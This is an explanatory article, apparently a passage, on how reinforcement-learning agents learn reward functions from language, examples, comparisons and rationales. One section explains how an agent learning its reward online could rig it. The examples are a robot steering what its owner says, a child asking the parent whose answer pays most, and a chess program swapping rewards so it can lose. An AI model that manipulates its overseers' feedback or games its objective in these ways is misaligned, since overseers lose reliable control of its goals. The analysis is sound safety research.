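# How agents learn what counts as reward: explanations, examples and working backward from success

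## What a reward function is and what it means not to be given the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and now and then it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts how it chooses actions to increase the total reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and to refine language models.

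What an agent learns to do depends on the rule that assigns its reward. That rule is short for a board game, but nobody has one that a computer could apply to a tidy kitchen or a considerate reply, so people have tried other ways of conveying the goal. They describe it in words, give reasons for their judgements, show finished work, have the agent work backward from a success, or leave the agent to infer the goal from what it finds. A corridor of five cells is enough to introduce the vocabulary needed to compare these methods.

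### A corridor with two exits

The corridor example comes from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field. The corridor has three open cells in a column (top, middle and bottom), with one exit above them and another below. The agent has two actions, up and down. Reaching either exit ends the attempt. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the lower exit and no reward for anything else.

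A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, which here is just the cell it occupies. A transition is one step and consists of a state, the action the agent takes in it and the state that follows. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions. The goal state is the one in which the task counts as done, here the lower exit. The agent receives reward only on the step from the bottom cell into that exit, so this step is the only rewarding transition.

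Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, write it as five items, (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In the corridor these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because "down" always moves the agent one cell down. "Markov" means that the next state depends on nothing earlier than the present state and action.
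- R is the reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or transition.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

The agent's own contribution is its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. "Always go down" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. To score a trajectory, one adds up its rewards and multiplies each by γ once for every step of delay. The result is the discounted return:

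G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from the top cell collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. If it first steps down and back up, the reward of 1 arrives on the fifth step and the return drops to about 0.66. Discounting therefore favours the short route, although the reward function contains nothing about speed. With γ = 1 the preference disappears. Going up or down from the middle cell would be worth the same, since an agent that goes up can still turn round.

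Value is the total future reward expected from a state or an action, with later reward discounted. Q(s,a) stands for the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent with a correct table of these numbers needs nothing more, because it can pick the action with the highest entry. To build the table it applies a one-step update after each transition:

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

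The update replaces the old entry with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. An exit has no next action, so a step into an exit is worth only its reward. Full replacement works in the corridor, but where chance affects the outcome, programmers move the old entry only part of the way toward the new number.

Murphy runs this starting with every entry at zero and an agent that usually picks the action with the highest entry and sometimes a random one. Its first attempt takes five steps. On the first four, the update comes to 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the table doesn't change. On the fifth, the agent enters the lower exit, and the entry for "down" in the bottom cell becomes 1. On the second attempt, the agent steps from the middle cell to the bottom one and records 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The top cell gets its first nonzero entry on the third attempt.

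| Value of "down" in | top cell | middle cell | bottom cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| after attempt 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| after attempt 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| after attempt 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

So value spreads backward from the goal even though the agent only moves forward. The update also works on transitions from any source, including old attempts and another system's logs. It works just as well on imagined steps, which a model predicts but the agent never takes.

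### Finding out that there is a goal

During those first four steps, nothing in the agent's table marks the lower exit as special. Its experience would be the same if the programmer had put the reward at the upper exit or had forgotten to include one. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent wanders until it first receives reward, because reward is its only information about the goal.

This is a small problem in the corridor, but many tasks have sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere and given only at or near success. An agent that starts in the top cell and chooses each step by coin toss reaches the lower exit before the upper one in 1 attempt out of 4. With 99 open cells instead of three, it does so in 1 out of 100. The corridor is also easy because a wrong step can be undone. If every upward step ended the attempt, the agent would have to choose correctly every time, and in a corridor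 of twenty cells, coin tosses would achieve that about once in a million attempts.

Designers often respond by rewarding progress, a practice known as reward shaping, which can help a great deal. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes how the developers of OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, rewarded a weighted mixture of signals that Dota experts had picked. When they tried rewarding only wins and penalising losses, training ran about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle.

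Shaping can also replace the goal with something else. If the corridor agent receives a reward of 0.5 each time it enters the bottom cell, its best policy is never to leave. Stepping up and down forever is worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.4, compared with 1 for going out through the exit. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a safe form of bonus. Each state s has a score Φ(s), and the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. The bonuses for going and coming back cancel, and the best policy stays the same. But to write a helpful Φ, a designer must already have a fair idea of which states are close to success, and that knowledge is often missing.

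### Two ways for the goal to be missing

So far, the designer of the corridor has known the goal, but the agent has not. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this is common. Developers generally know what the task is, though not how to do it, yet they make the agent discover the goal through scattered rewards. For tasks such as navigation or assembly, they could simply supply the goal. "Knowing the goal" here means only that the agent's program can work out the reward of a state it has never visited. The 2018 method assumes this, since the agent can draw goal states from a known set and query the reward function at any time.

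Sometimes the designer has no statement of the goal that a computer can evaluate. Mathewson calls this the Reward Problem and distinguishes it from the problem that most of the field studies, which is how to maximise a given reward efficiently.

Even in Go, where the Reward Problem seems not to arise, the developers of AlphaGo had to make a choice about scoring. A win earns +1, a loss −1 and every other move zero, but Mathewson notes that they had to adopt a particular set of scoring rules because rule sets disagree about some rare positions. Specifying a reward for racing was harder. The agent that Sony AI trained for the driving game Gran Turismo, in work published in 2022, had to respect standards of sportsmanship that nobody had fully specified. The developers rewarded progress round the track. Behind a fast enough opponent, the agent learned to follow and collect its reward without risking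 a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. They learned what their stated goal had left out by watching the agent satisfy it. A game is at least a program to which somebody can attach a score, unlike the real world.

People use the phrase "the agent doesn't know the goal" for both situations, but a remedy for one does not solve the other. Telling the corridor agent where the lower exit is solves its problem completely, but a designer who cannot say what fair driving is has no such information to give. And even with a flawless reward function, an agent can still fail a million times if it can learn about the reward only by happening to receive it.

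Instructions in ordinary language fall somewhere in between. A Minecraft player who wants an agent to "shear the sheep to obtain wool" knows the goal and has stated it. But, as Murphy observes, it can be hard to tell from a single state or a single step whether the agent has achieved it. Luketina and colleagues similarly concluded in 2019 that using instruction-following agents more widely requires an automatic way to check whether they have done what they were told.

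Some goals may not have a reward function that captures them. The reward hypothesis holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Murphy concludes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The corridor shows one difficulty. No rule based only on the present cell and the next one can reward "visit the top cell at some point, then leave by the lower exit". A designer can fix this by adding to the state a record of whether the agent has been to the top, which is easy if the designer knows in advance which parts of the past matter.

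Where no statement exists, the agent has to infer the goal from evidence, and it then meets reward ambiguity: several different reward functions fit the same evidence. Someone who walks from the top cell to the lower exit may want the lower exit, or may only want to avoid the upper one. Both explanations fit the walk exactly, and they recommend different things in a corridor with a third exit. (That different rewards can share a best policy is also a matter of proof, as the shaping result shows.)

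### Two uses of backward steps

Several methods reason backward in time, and they do so for unrelated purposes.

Suppose the corridor agent has learned that the lower exit gives a reward of 1. It can then work out that the action "down" leads there from the bottom cell, so that cell's entry becomes 1. The same reasoning from the bottom cell gives the middle one 0.9, and one more repetition gives the top cell 0.81. These three imagined steps fill in the column that took Murphy's agent three attempts, and the agent need not have been near the exit. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* builds on this idea by training a backward model, which predicts the state that came before a given state, and running it from known goals. The agent already has the goal, and the backward steps help it learn how to get there.

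Now suppose that nobody has told the agent about either exit, and it finds a worn track in the floor running from the top cell to the lower exit. This time the agent can see the route but doesn't have the reward function. It can again work backward, from the track to the walks that made it, and from those walks to what the walkers were after.

An agent discovers its errors differently in the two uses. A backward model with no experience of the walls in some part of a maze will probably predict steps straight through them. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* describes how the agent then heads for the goal, discovers the wall, and updates the model and the values. If the agent is wrong about what people wanted, moving through the maze won't expose the error. It goes efficiently to the wrong exit and succeeds by the reward function it has inferred. It can discover the mistake only through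 further evidence from people.

### The eight cases

People can offer several kinds of evidence about the goal. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person performs to show how to do a task. A success example is a state in which the task is finished, without the steps that led to it. A comparison is a person's judgement that one trajectory or answer is better than another. A rationale is a short statement of why someone made a judgement. A feature is a measurable aspect of a state or trajectory, such as its distance from some object.

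When the agent starts from a known success, either to predict earlier steps or to practise close to the goal, the designer can state the goal, but reaching it is difficult. The makers of a game without instructions also know the goal but deliberately withhold it. The designer's lack of a stated goal matters most when the agent infers people's wishes from a state they left behind, or when people can recognise a good result but cannot describe one. Words, rationales and success examples each specify part of the goal. In the last column, "forward" means the agent reasons from a state to what may follow, and "backward" means it reasons from a state to what came before.

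| Case | What the agent receives | What it must infer | Direction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in words | An instruction or description | Which states satisfy the words | Forward |
| Reason behind a judgement | A comparison or other judgement, with a rationale | Which features mattered, and how they apply to new trajectories | Forward |
| Finished task | Success examples | Which other states count as finished, and which actions lead to them | Forward |
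| Steps before a success | A goal state or a rewarding transition | Which states, and in some versions which actions, could have come before it | Backward, from the success |
| Practice next to the goal | A goal state and starting points close to it | How to reach the goal from starts further and further away | Forward on each attempt, while the starting points move backward |
| State that people left behind | A state of surroundings in which people have already acted | What those people wanted | Backward, from the present to past actions |
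| Game with no stated goal | Observations and a set of possible actions | The rules and the goal together | Forward, by exploring |
| Goal that people recognise but cannot describe | Judgements of particular results, without an adequate explanation | A reward function that also fits results nobody has judged | Forward |

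## Telling an agent in words what is wanted

People seldom state a goal completely before setting a robot to work. Instead, they watch it and comment. If a household robot goes to the kitchen to recharge, its owner may say "You should have gone to the living room" or complain about finding it in the kitchen. When the robot does well, the owner may just say "Great job", which leaves out what was good. None of these remarks contains a number, and none is attached to a comparison, as a rationale is. An agent that learns from them has to work out what each remark refers to and turn it into evidence about the reward function.

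Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, proposed a method for doing this with whatever the teacher happens to type. Most earlier systems accepted one kind of input, such as commands or a signal for "good" and "bad". The method assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of features:

R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

Each φ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each weight w is how much the teacher values that feature. The agent acts, the teacher comments, and the agent revises its estimate of the weights before acting again.

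### From a remark to new weights

The agent first decides what the remark refers to. Sumers and colleagues distinguish three forms of feedback, and they trained a simple classifier on 685 hand-labelled remarks to tell them apart. Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism, such as "Great job". It refers to what the agent has just done, so the relevant features are those of its last trajectory. Imperative feedback, such as "You should have gone to the living room", refers to something the agent could have done instead, so the relevant features are those of that action. Descriptive feedback, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", names a feature directly.

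A standard sentiment tool built for social media text then scores the remark between −1 and 1, and the method multiplies that score by 30. "Keep it up excellent" gets +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" gets −16.

The last step is a regression, in which the agent looks for weights that would explain the teacher's tone. It treats the score ζ as the summed weight of the relevant features plus some noise, with a variance of ½. It starts with an estimate of 0 for every weight and a variance of 25, which puts each weight between −10 and 10 with a probability of about 95%. When a remark concerns a single feature whose weight has the estimate m and the variance v, the update is:

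K = v / (v + ½)
new m = m + K(ζ − m)
new v = (1 − K)v

Suppose the robot's only features are "living room" and "kitchen", and it hears "You should have gone to the living room". This remark is imperative and refers to the living room, but it contains no praise or blame, so suppose the sentiment tool returns 0. The simplest version of the method, the "literal" model, treats that score as evidence of the living room's value. Its estimate for the living room stays at 0 while the variance falls from 25 to 0.49, so the robot becomes much more confident that the living room is worth nothing.

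The "pragmatic" model fixes this with two assumptions. The first is that people who mention something without judging it usually want it, so a neutral score becomes +15. K is then 25/25.5, or 0.98, and the living room's weight goes from 0 to 14.7. If the robot recharges there next time and the teacher says "Keep it up excellent", K is only about 0.5 and the weight rises to 15.8. The second assumption is that people mention what matters, so after each remark the model makes another update with a score of −30 on everything the teacher didn't mention. With only two features, this lowers the kitchen's weight to −29.4, which is a large change to infer from the teacher not mentioning it.

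A single remark can also leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose the living room is the only place where the family can see the robot, and "in view" is also a feature. The method splits the remark's effect equally between the two features. Both weights rise to 14.4, but each keeps a variance of about 13, while the variance of their average drops to 0.48. The robot now has a good estimate of the features' combined value but little information about which one the owner cares about.

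Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 participants for a two-player game to study how people give feedback. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a level and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages afterwards. Over ten levels, 63% of rounds contained evaluative feedback, 34% contained descriptive feedback and 6% contained imperative feedback. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and shift to praise as the learners improved.

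The researchers then paired each of 148 new participants with one of three artificial learners: the literal model, the pragmatic model or a small neural network. They had trained the network on the earlier games to predict the weights directly from a message and a trajectory. The scores below are percentages of the best possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
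| Literal model | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic model | 42.8 |
| Human learner | 44.3 |

The human learners could see their running score and the models could not, but the models' designers had written word lists for the game's shapes, colours and corners. In a real house, much of the difficulty would be in matching phrases like "over there, by the thing" to an action, which the game hardly tested. The neural network also made errors on negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

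### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers and colleagues also trained the pragmatic model on one form of feedback at a time, and it scored 58.2 with descriptions and 31.7 with imperatives. Yet most research on language for agents had focused on instructions. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) treated instructions as evidence of wider preferences. A traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has chosen to identify the flight by its airline. A booking system can infer that the airline matters, but remain uncertain whether the traveller likes expensive flights in general.

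Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked when a helpful speaker should use each form. In their example, a guide advises a mushroom picker. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour value (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its pattern value (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). The picker visits a series of patches, each with three different mushrooms, and takes one mushroom from each patch. This setting is a contextual bandit, a Markov decision process with only one step, so the picker doesn't need to plan ahead.

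The guide speaks once, at the first patch. An instruction names one of the nine mushrooms. The listener takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". The listener discards every reward function that contradicts it and picks the mushroom that looks best on average under the rest, with a few random slips. The guide chooses the utterance with the highest utility:

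U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward expected from the patch in front of the listener, and U_future is the average reward expected from an unknown patch. The horizon, H, is the number of patches the listener will visit before hearing anything more. It measures the listener's autonomy, so at H = 1 the guide supervises every choice.

Take a first patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). Working through the formula gives these utilities:

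| Utterance | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.12 |

The instruction is perfect for this patch but nearly useless afterwards, because two out of three patches contain no spotted red mushroom. On a long trip, the remark about green is the most useful thing to know, though it doesn't help in this patch. The guide should therefore shift from instructions to descriptions as the listener becomes more independent.

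A listener can reverse this reasoning to infer which reward functions would have led a helpful guide to choose a given utterance. The inference depends on the horizon H, because a guide thinking only of the present patch reveals little about other mushrooms. If the listener doesn't know H, it can estimate H and the reward function together, because an instruction suggests a short horizon and a description suggests a long one.

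The researchers tested this with 99 participants, who played the guide and chose 2,772 utterances from menus. They favoured instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4. A listener that took their words literally earned an average of 0.79 per future patch, while one that inferred both horizon and reward from them earned 0.94. When an agent used the literal reading as a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 10.2 points less over 25 choices than if it had always chosen the best mushroom. The shortfall was 9.6 points when it started from the inferred reward function and 12.1 when it had no advice.

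Participants were more honest than the model predicted. A guide who cares only about the listener's reward should exaggerate. In the patch above, at H = 2, the false claim "spots are worth 2" has a utility of 0.81, while the true claim "spots are worth 1" has a utility of 0.69. People regularly chose the true claim anyway, so a listener could safely infer more from their words than the one studied here did. The experiment leaves out dialogue and tasks of more than one step, and it assumes that both sides agree on what each word refers to.

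### Checking whether the words have come true

Plain instructions also raise the problem of agreeing on what words refer to. "Build an L-like shape from red blocks" has many correct results, because the L can be in any place or orientation and the other blocks can lie anywhere. A programmer who wants to reward the correct results has to write an interpreter for the whole instruction language.

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a model to check whether an instruction has been carried out. Their system, AGILE, starts from a set of instructions, each paired with a picture of a goal state that satisfies it. One network, the policy, takes an instruction and acts. The other, the reward model, takes an instruction c and a state s and outputs D(c,s), the probability that s fulfils c. The policy receives a reward of 1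 when D(c,s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The reward model is trained to give a high probability to the examples and a low one to states that the policy has produced. This works while the policy is bad, but once it improves, many of its states fulfil the instruction and the reward model learns to reject them. As a crude fix, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the policy's states by D(c,s), discarded the top 75% as possible successes and used only the rest as negative examples. When they discarded fewer, training started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

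The researchers tested AGILE in a small grid world where the agent carries coloured blocks. On 990 instructions about positions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square, it succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. The same learning algorithm with a hand-programmed, perfectly accurate reward function learned more slowly, and needed an additional training task to reach 99.9%. The researchers suspect that the reward model's early mistakes helped. At first, 20 to 50% of its rewards were for states that didn't satisfy the instruction, which gave the policy something to learn from when real successes were rare.

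AGILE handled instructions that the researchers had held back from training as well as those it had trained on, but it needed many examples. It reached 60% with 8,000 and needed more than 100,000 for its best performance. Shapes such as the L were harder. Human judges accepted 58% of the results overall, with 92% accepted when the grid held only the four blocks needed and 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way. The agent usually headed for the right shape and got stuck.

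Separating the goal from the means allowed the reward model to be reused when the agent had to carry out the same instructions differently. When the researchers made the red squares immovable, success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with the unchanged reward model raised success to 69%.

### Reward functions from language models

AGILE learned its small vocabulary from scratch, whereas a large language model starts with far more knowledge of what words mean. Researchers now use such models either to write the reward function as a program or to score trajectories directly.

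In the first, a prompt describes the task and lists the variables the simulator provides, such as the position of a gripper. *MLREF* (2026) prompts the model to act as a "reward engineer" and write a function that will help the agent learn the task. The best-known system of this kind, Eureka, appeared in 2023. It has the language model write several programs, trains an agent on them, then gives the model a summary of the training and has it write improved versions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, credits Eureka with designing rewards better than human experts do. Text2Reward, from the same period, lets a person describe what the current program gets wrong.

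Later work has mostly tried to make the search use less computation or to organise it better. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system called CARD, which revises the program from sample trajectories without training a new agent every time. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Eureka and similar systems write one program for a whole task, which makes the programs complicated and the search long. In its alternative, the language model first splits the task into short stages.

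The program can only use variables that the simulator measures. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that if those variables miss something important, a program can be exact and still reward the wrong behaviour. For instance, if nothing records whether a glass has cracked, no program can penalise cracking it.

A language model can also add requirements that nobody asked for. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), researchers had a model write reward functions once, without the usual rounds of correction. For a simulated walking body, it wrote a function that penalised moving faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres. Neither was wrong in this task, and the function in effect rewarded the agent for not moving forward. Yet the same procedure gave the best of the three starting points they tried on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks.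 Because the researchers deliberately left out revision, the result mainly shows that a first draft needs testing. Eureka's training summaries serve that purpose, although somebody still has to supply the measure of success used to judge the drafts.

In the second approach, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, is given a video of the robot and rates how far it has carried out the instruction, so no list of variables is needed. This comes close to the automatic check that Luketina and colleagues called for in 2019. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots, each with a human-verified score from 1 to 5. No model did well across all the tasks. In three simulated tasks, they also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the agents trained with it.

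They then trained two fairly small models of their own. Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so they made examples of failure by pairing a successful video with an instruction it didn't fulfil, or by cutting the video off before the end. The two models ranked first and fourth of the 22. On a real robot, the larger one produced better policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though not as good as those trained on rewards from people.

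A more basic weakness is that a model's score can depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) varied only the instruction's wording for each video. "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" ask for the same thing, but a model could give the same video 1 for one wording and 5 for the other. The researchers collected 21,673 such rewordings for 2,390 videos. The table shows how often a model scored the same video as both a failure (1 or 2) and a success (4 or 5).

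| Model | Synonyms swapped | Action reworded as end result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 11% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 9% |

These figures look worse than what a user giving one instruction would see, because each video had about nine rewordings and a single contradiction was enough to count. The right-hand column gives 30% for GPT-5.1, but its verdict changed in 10% of cases when each rewording was counted separately. The RoboReward models also had an advantage, since the test videos came from the same collection as their training data. Still, when Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of several trajectories, the models with more contradictions picked worse ones, even if their average error was similar. Newer models may be more consistent,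 but in this sample neither greater size nor explicit reasoning reliably helped.

Models can also approve too many failures. *VLAW* (2026) reports this problem with a vision-language model that answered yes or no to whether a robot had succeeded. The researchers instead counted a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. False approvals fell substantially in a small check of 40 hand-labelled trajectories. AGILE seems to have benefited from lenient rewards early on, but its reward model kept learning and grew stricter, whereas a fixed model that approves failures will keep reinforcing them.

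### An agent that can steer what it is told

In all the methods described so far, the agent treats people's words as evidence about what they want. An agent that is still learning its reward function while acting on it can influence what people say. If it plans far enough ahead, it may find that the easiest way to get a high reward is to get people to say things that imply an easier goal.

The 2020 agents had no such incentive, because they chose the trajectory that looked best under their current weights and didn't plan for the teacher's next message. A planning agent could have one if it scored a neutral mention at +15, as the pragmatic model does. For example, such a robot might prefer the kitchen because it is close, and could keep going there until its owner mutters "kitchen again", which would raise the kitchen's weight to 14.7.

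*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker scores 10 points under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor scores only 1 under the doctor's. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The child also loses 1 point for asking its mother, whichever reward function turns out to be right.

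| | By the banker's reward function | By the doctor's reward function | What the child expects to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 9, since she will say "banker" |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | 1, since he will say "doctor" |

Asking the father is better under either reward function, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. It already knows both answers, so it learns nothing from her. It is giving up a point to choose its own reward function.

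Armstrong and colleagues define two properties of a learning process that would rule out such behaviour. The learning process is the rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions based on a complete history of actions and observations.

- A process is **unriggable** if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with. To find the expected reward function, one averages the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The child's process is riggable, since the average is the banker's function if it asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father.
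- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's observations merely help it find out which environment it is in. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is a reward function, h the history and μ ranges over the possible environments. Nothing the agent does appears in P(R | μ).

If the parents are certain to agree and the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the answer without changing it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable. Suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss between the two functions. The process is unriggable because the child expects an even mixture of the functions whichever parent it asks. But if the parents disagree, the answer still depends on which one it asks,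 so the process is influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will still swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

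The researchers also trained agents in a grid world with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent learned to avoid them. As long as it hadn't asked, it counted the banker's function as 50% likely, so it went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. Under the doctor's function, it earned −0.1 and would have earned 0.9 by going to the stethoscope. These toy experiments show what follows from maximising such an objective, but they don't show how often a practical system would learn to avoid asking.

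The proposed remedy is to define the reward function counterfactually. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the function itself. Telling it to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on removes this incentive, because tampering with the envelope reveals nothing about that function. More generally, the designer fixes a default policy, and the right reward function is the one the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. In the grid world, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer determined the reward function whether or not the agent asked her.

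This requires the agent to estimate what would have happened under the default, which was easy in a grid of twelve squares. The designer has to choose the default in advance, and also define "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy them in some unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and an owner who corrects a robot as it works is modifying the process while it runs.

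## Giving the reason behind a judgement

People who can't describe a goal completely can often still say which of two attempts is better. A comparison takes only a few seconds, but it conveys at most one bit of information and doesn't reveal the reason for the choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the arm picks up a large red box in one trajectory and a small blue one in the other, and the person prefers the large red one. A reward function that rewards redness fits these preferences perfectly, so if the robot later finds a large blue box next to a small red one, it may take the small one.

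More comparisons of the same boxes wouldn't help, because they would all fit both explanations. A rationale such as "because the box is larger" would settle the question for a human listener. Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe, which extends the standard way of learning a reward function from comparisons so that an agent can use the rationale too.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that people usually prefer the trajectory with more reward, and that they do so more reliably when the difference is larger:

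P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total discounted reward of trajectory A. If A and B have the same reward, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2.

During training, the program adjusts the reward function to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 when that probability is 88% and 0.69 when it is 50%. A model that rewards redness gets the same loss on the boxes as a model that rewards size, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

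### Splitting the reward along the stated reason

ReCouPLe represents trajectories, task descriptions and rationales as vectors, which are lists of numbers, all of the same length. A fixed language model converts the task description into a vector t and the rationale into a vector u. A neural network called the encoder converts the trajectory into a vector e, and only the encoder is trained. The reward of a trajectory is e·t, the sum of the products of the matching entries of e and t.

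The method then splits e into a part that points in the same direction as the rationale and a part at right angles to it:

e∥ = ((e·u) / (u·u)) u
e⊥ = e − e∥

This splits the reward as well. The reason-aligned reward is r∥ = e∥·t, the residual reward is r⊥ = e⊥·t, and the two add up to the full reward. ReCouPLe trains the encoder with three losses:

- The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to r∥ alone, so the encoder has to account for the person's choice along the direction of the stated reason.
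- The consistency loss discourages the encoder from explaining the choice through the residual. In the strict version, ReCouPLe-EC, it is (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², which is zero only if both trajectories have the same residual reward. The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, trains the preferred trajectory's lead in r∥ to be larger than its lead in r⊥, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the full reward.
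- The ratio loss applies when |r∥| exceeds a chosen fraction of |r∥| + |r⊥|. It stops the encoder from squeezing the whole reward into the stated reason, which would leave no room for anything else that matters in the task.

### The boxes in two dimensions

Suppose the vectors have two entries. The rationale "because the box is larger" is u = (1, 0), and the task description is t = (1, 1). The reason-aligned reward is then the first entry of e, and the residual reward is the second.

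Suppose the encoder places the trajectory with the large red box at (1, 3) and the one with the small blue box at (1, 1). Their rewards are 4 and 2, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the person's choice a probability of 88%. But the rewards differ only in the residual. The reason-aligned rewards are both 1, which gives a probability of only 50%, and the strict consistency loss is (3 − 1)² = 4. If the encoder moves the large red box's trajectory to (3, 1), the full reward is still 4, but the reason-aligned probability rises to 88% and the consistency loss falls to zero.

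This doesn't yet solve the problem. The encoder might have moved the trajectory to (3, 1) because the box was red. The language model supplies a direction for "larger", but the encoder has to learn which trajectories belong in that direction, and it can't learn this from a single comparison.

A second task with the same rationale but the opposite colours helps. Suppose the robot also has to place the larger box in a bin, and this time the larger box is blue. The table shows three things the encoder might have learned, using the same t for both tasks to keep the arithmetic simple.

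| What the encoder has learned | First task: probability of choosing large red, full reward | The same, reason-aligned reward only | Strict consistency loss | Second task: probability of choosing large blue, reason-aligned reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redness raises the second entry | 88% | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| Redness raises the first entry | 88% | 88% | 0 | 12% |
| Size raises the first entry | 88% | 88% | 0 | 88% |

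Only size fits both tasks. An encoder could still learn "red when picking up, blue when placing" instead, but that rule is more complicated than "larger". An ordinary reward model trained on both tasks can more easily keep a separate colour rule for each, because each task has its own vector t and no shared rationale links them. Much of ReCouPLe's benefit should therefore come from rationales that recur across tasks, and Hwang and colleagues' colour tests all combined tasks with opposite colour schemes.

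### Tests with swapped colours

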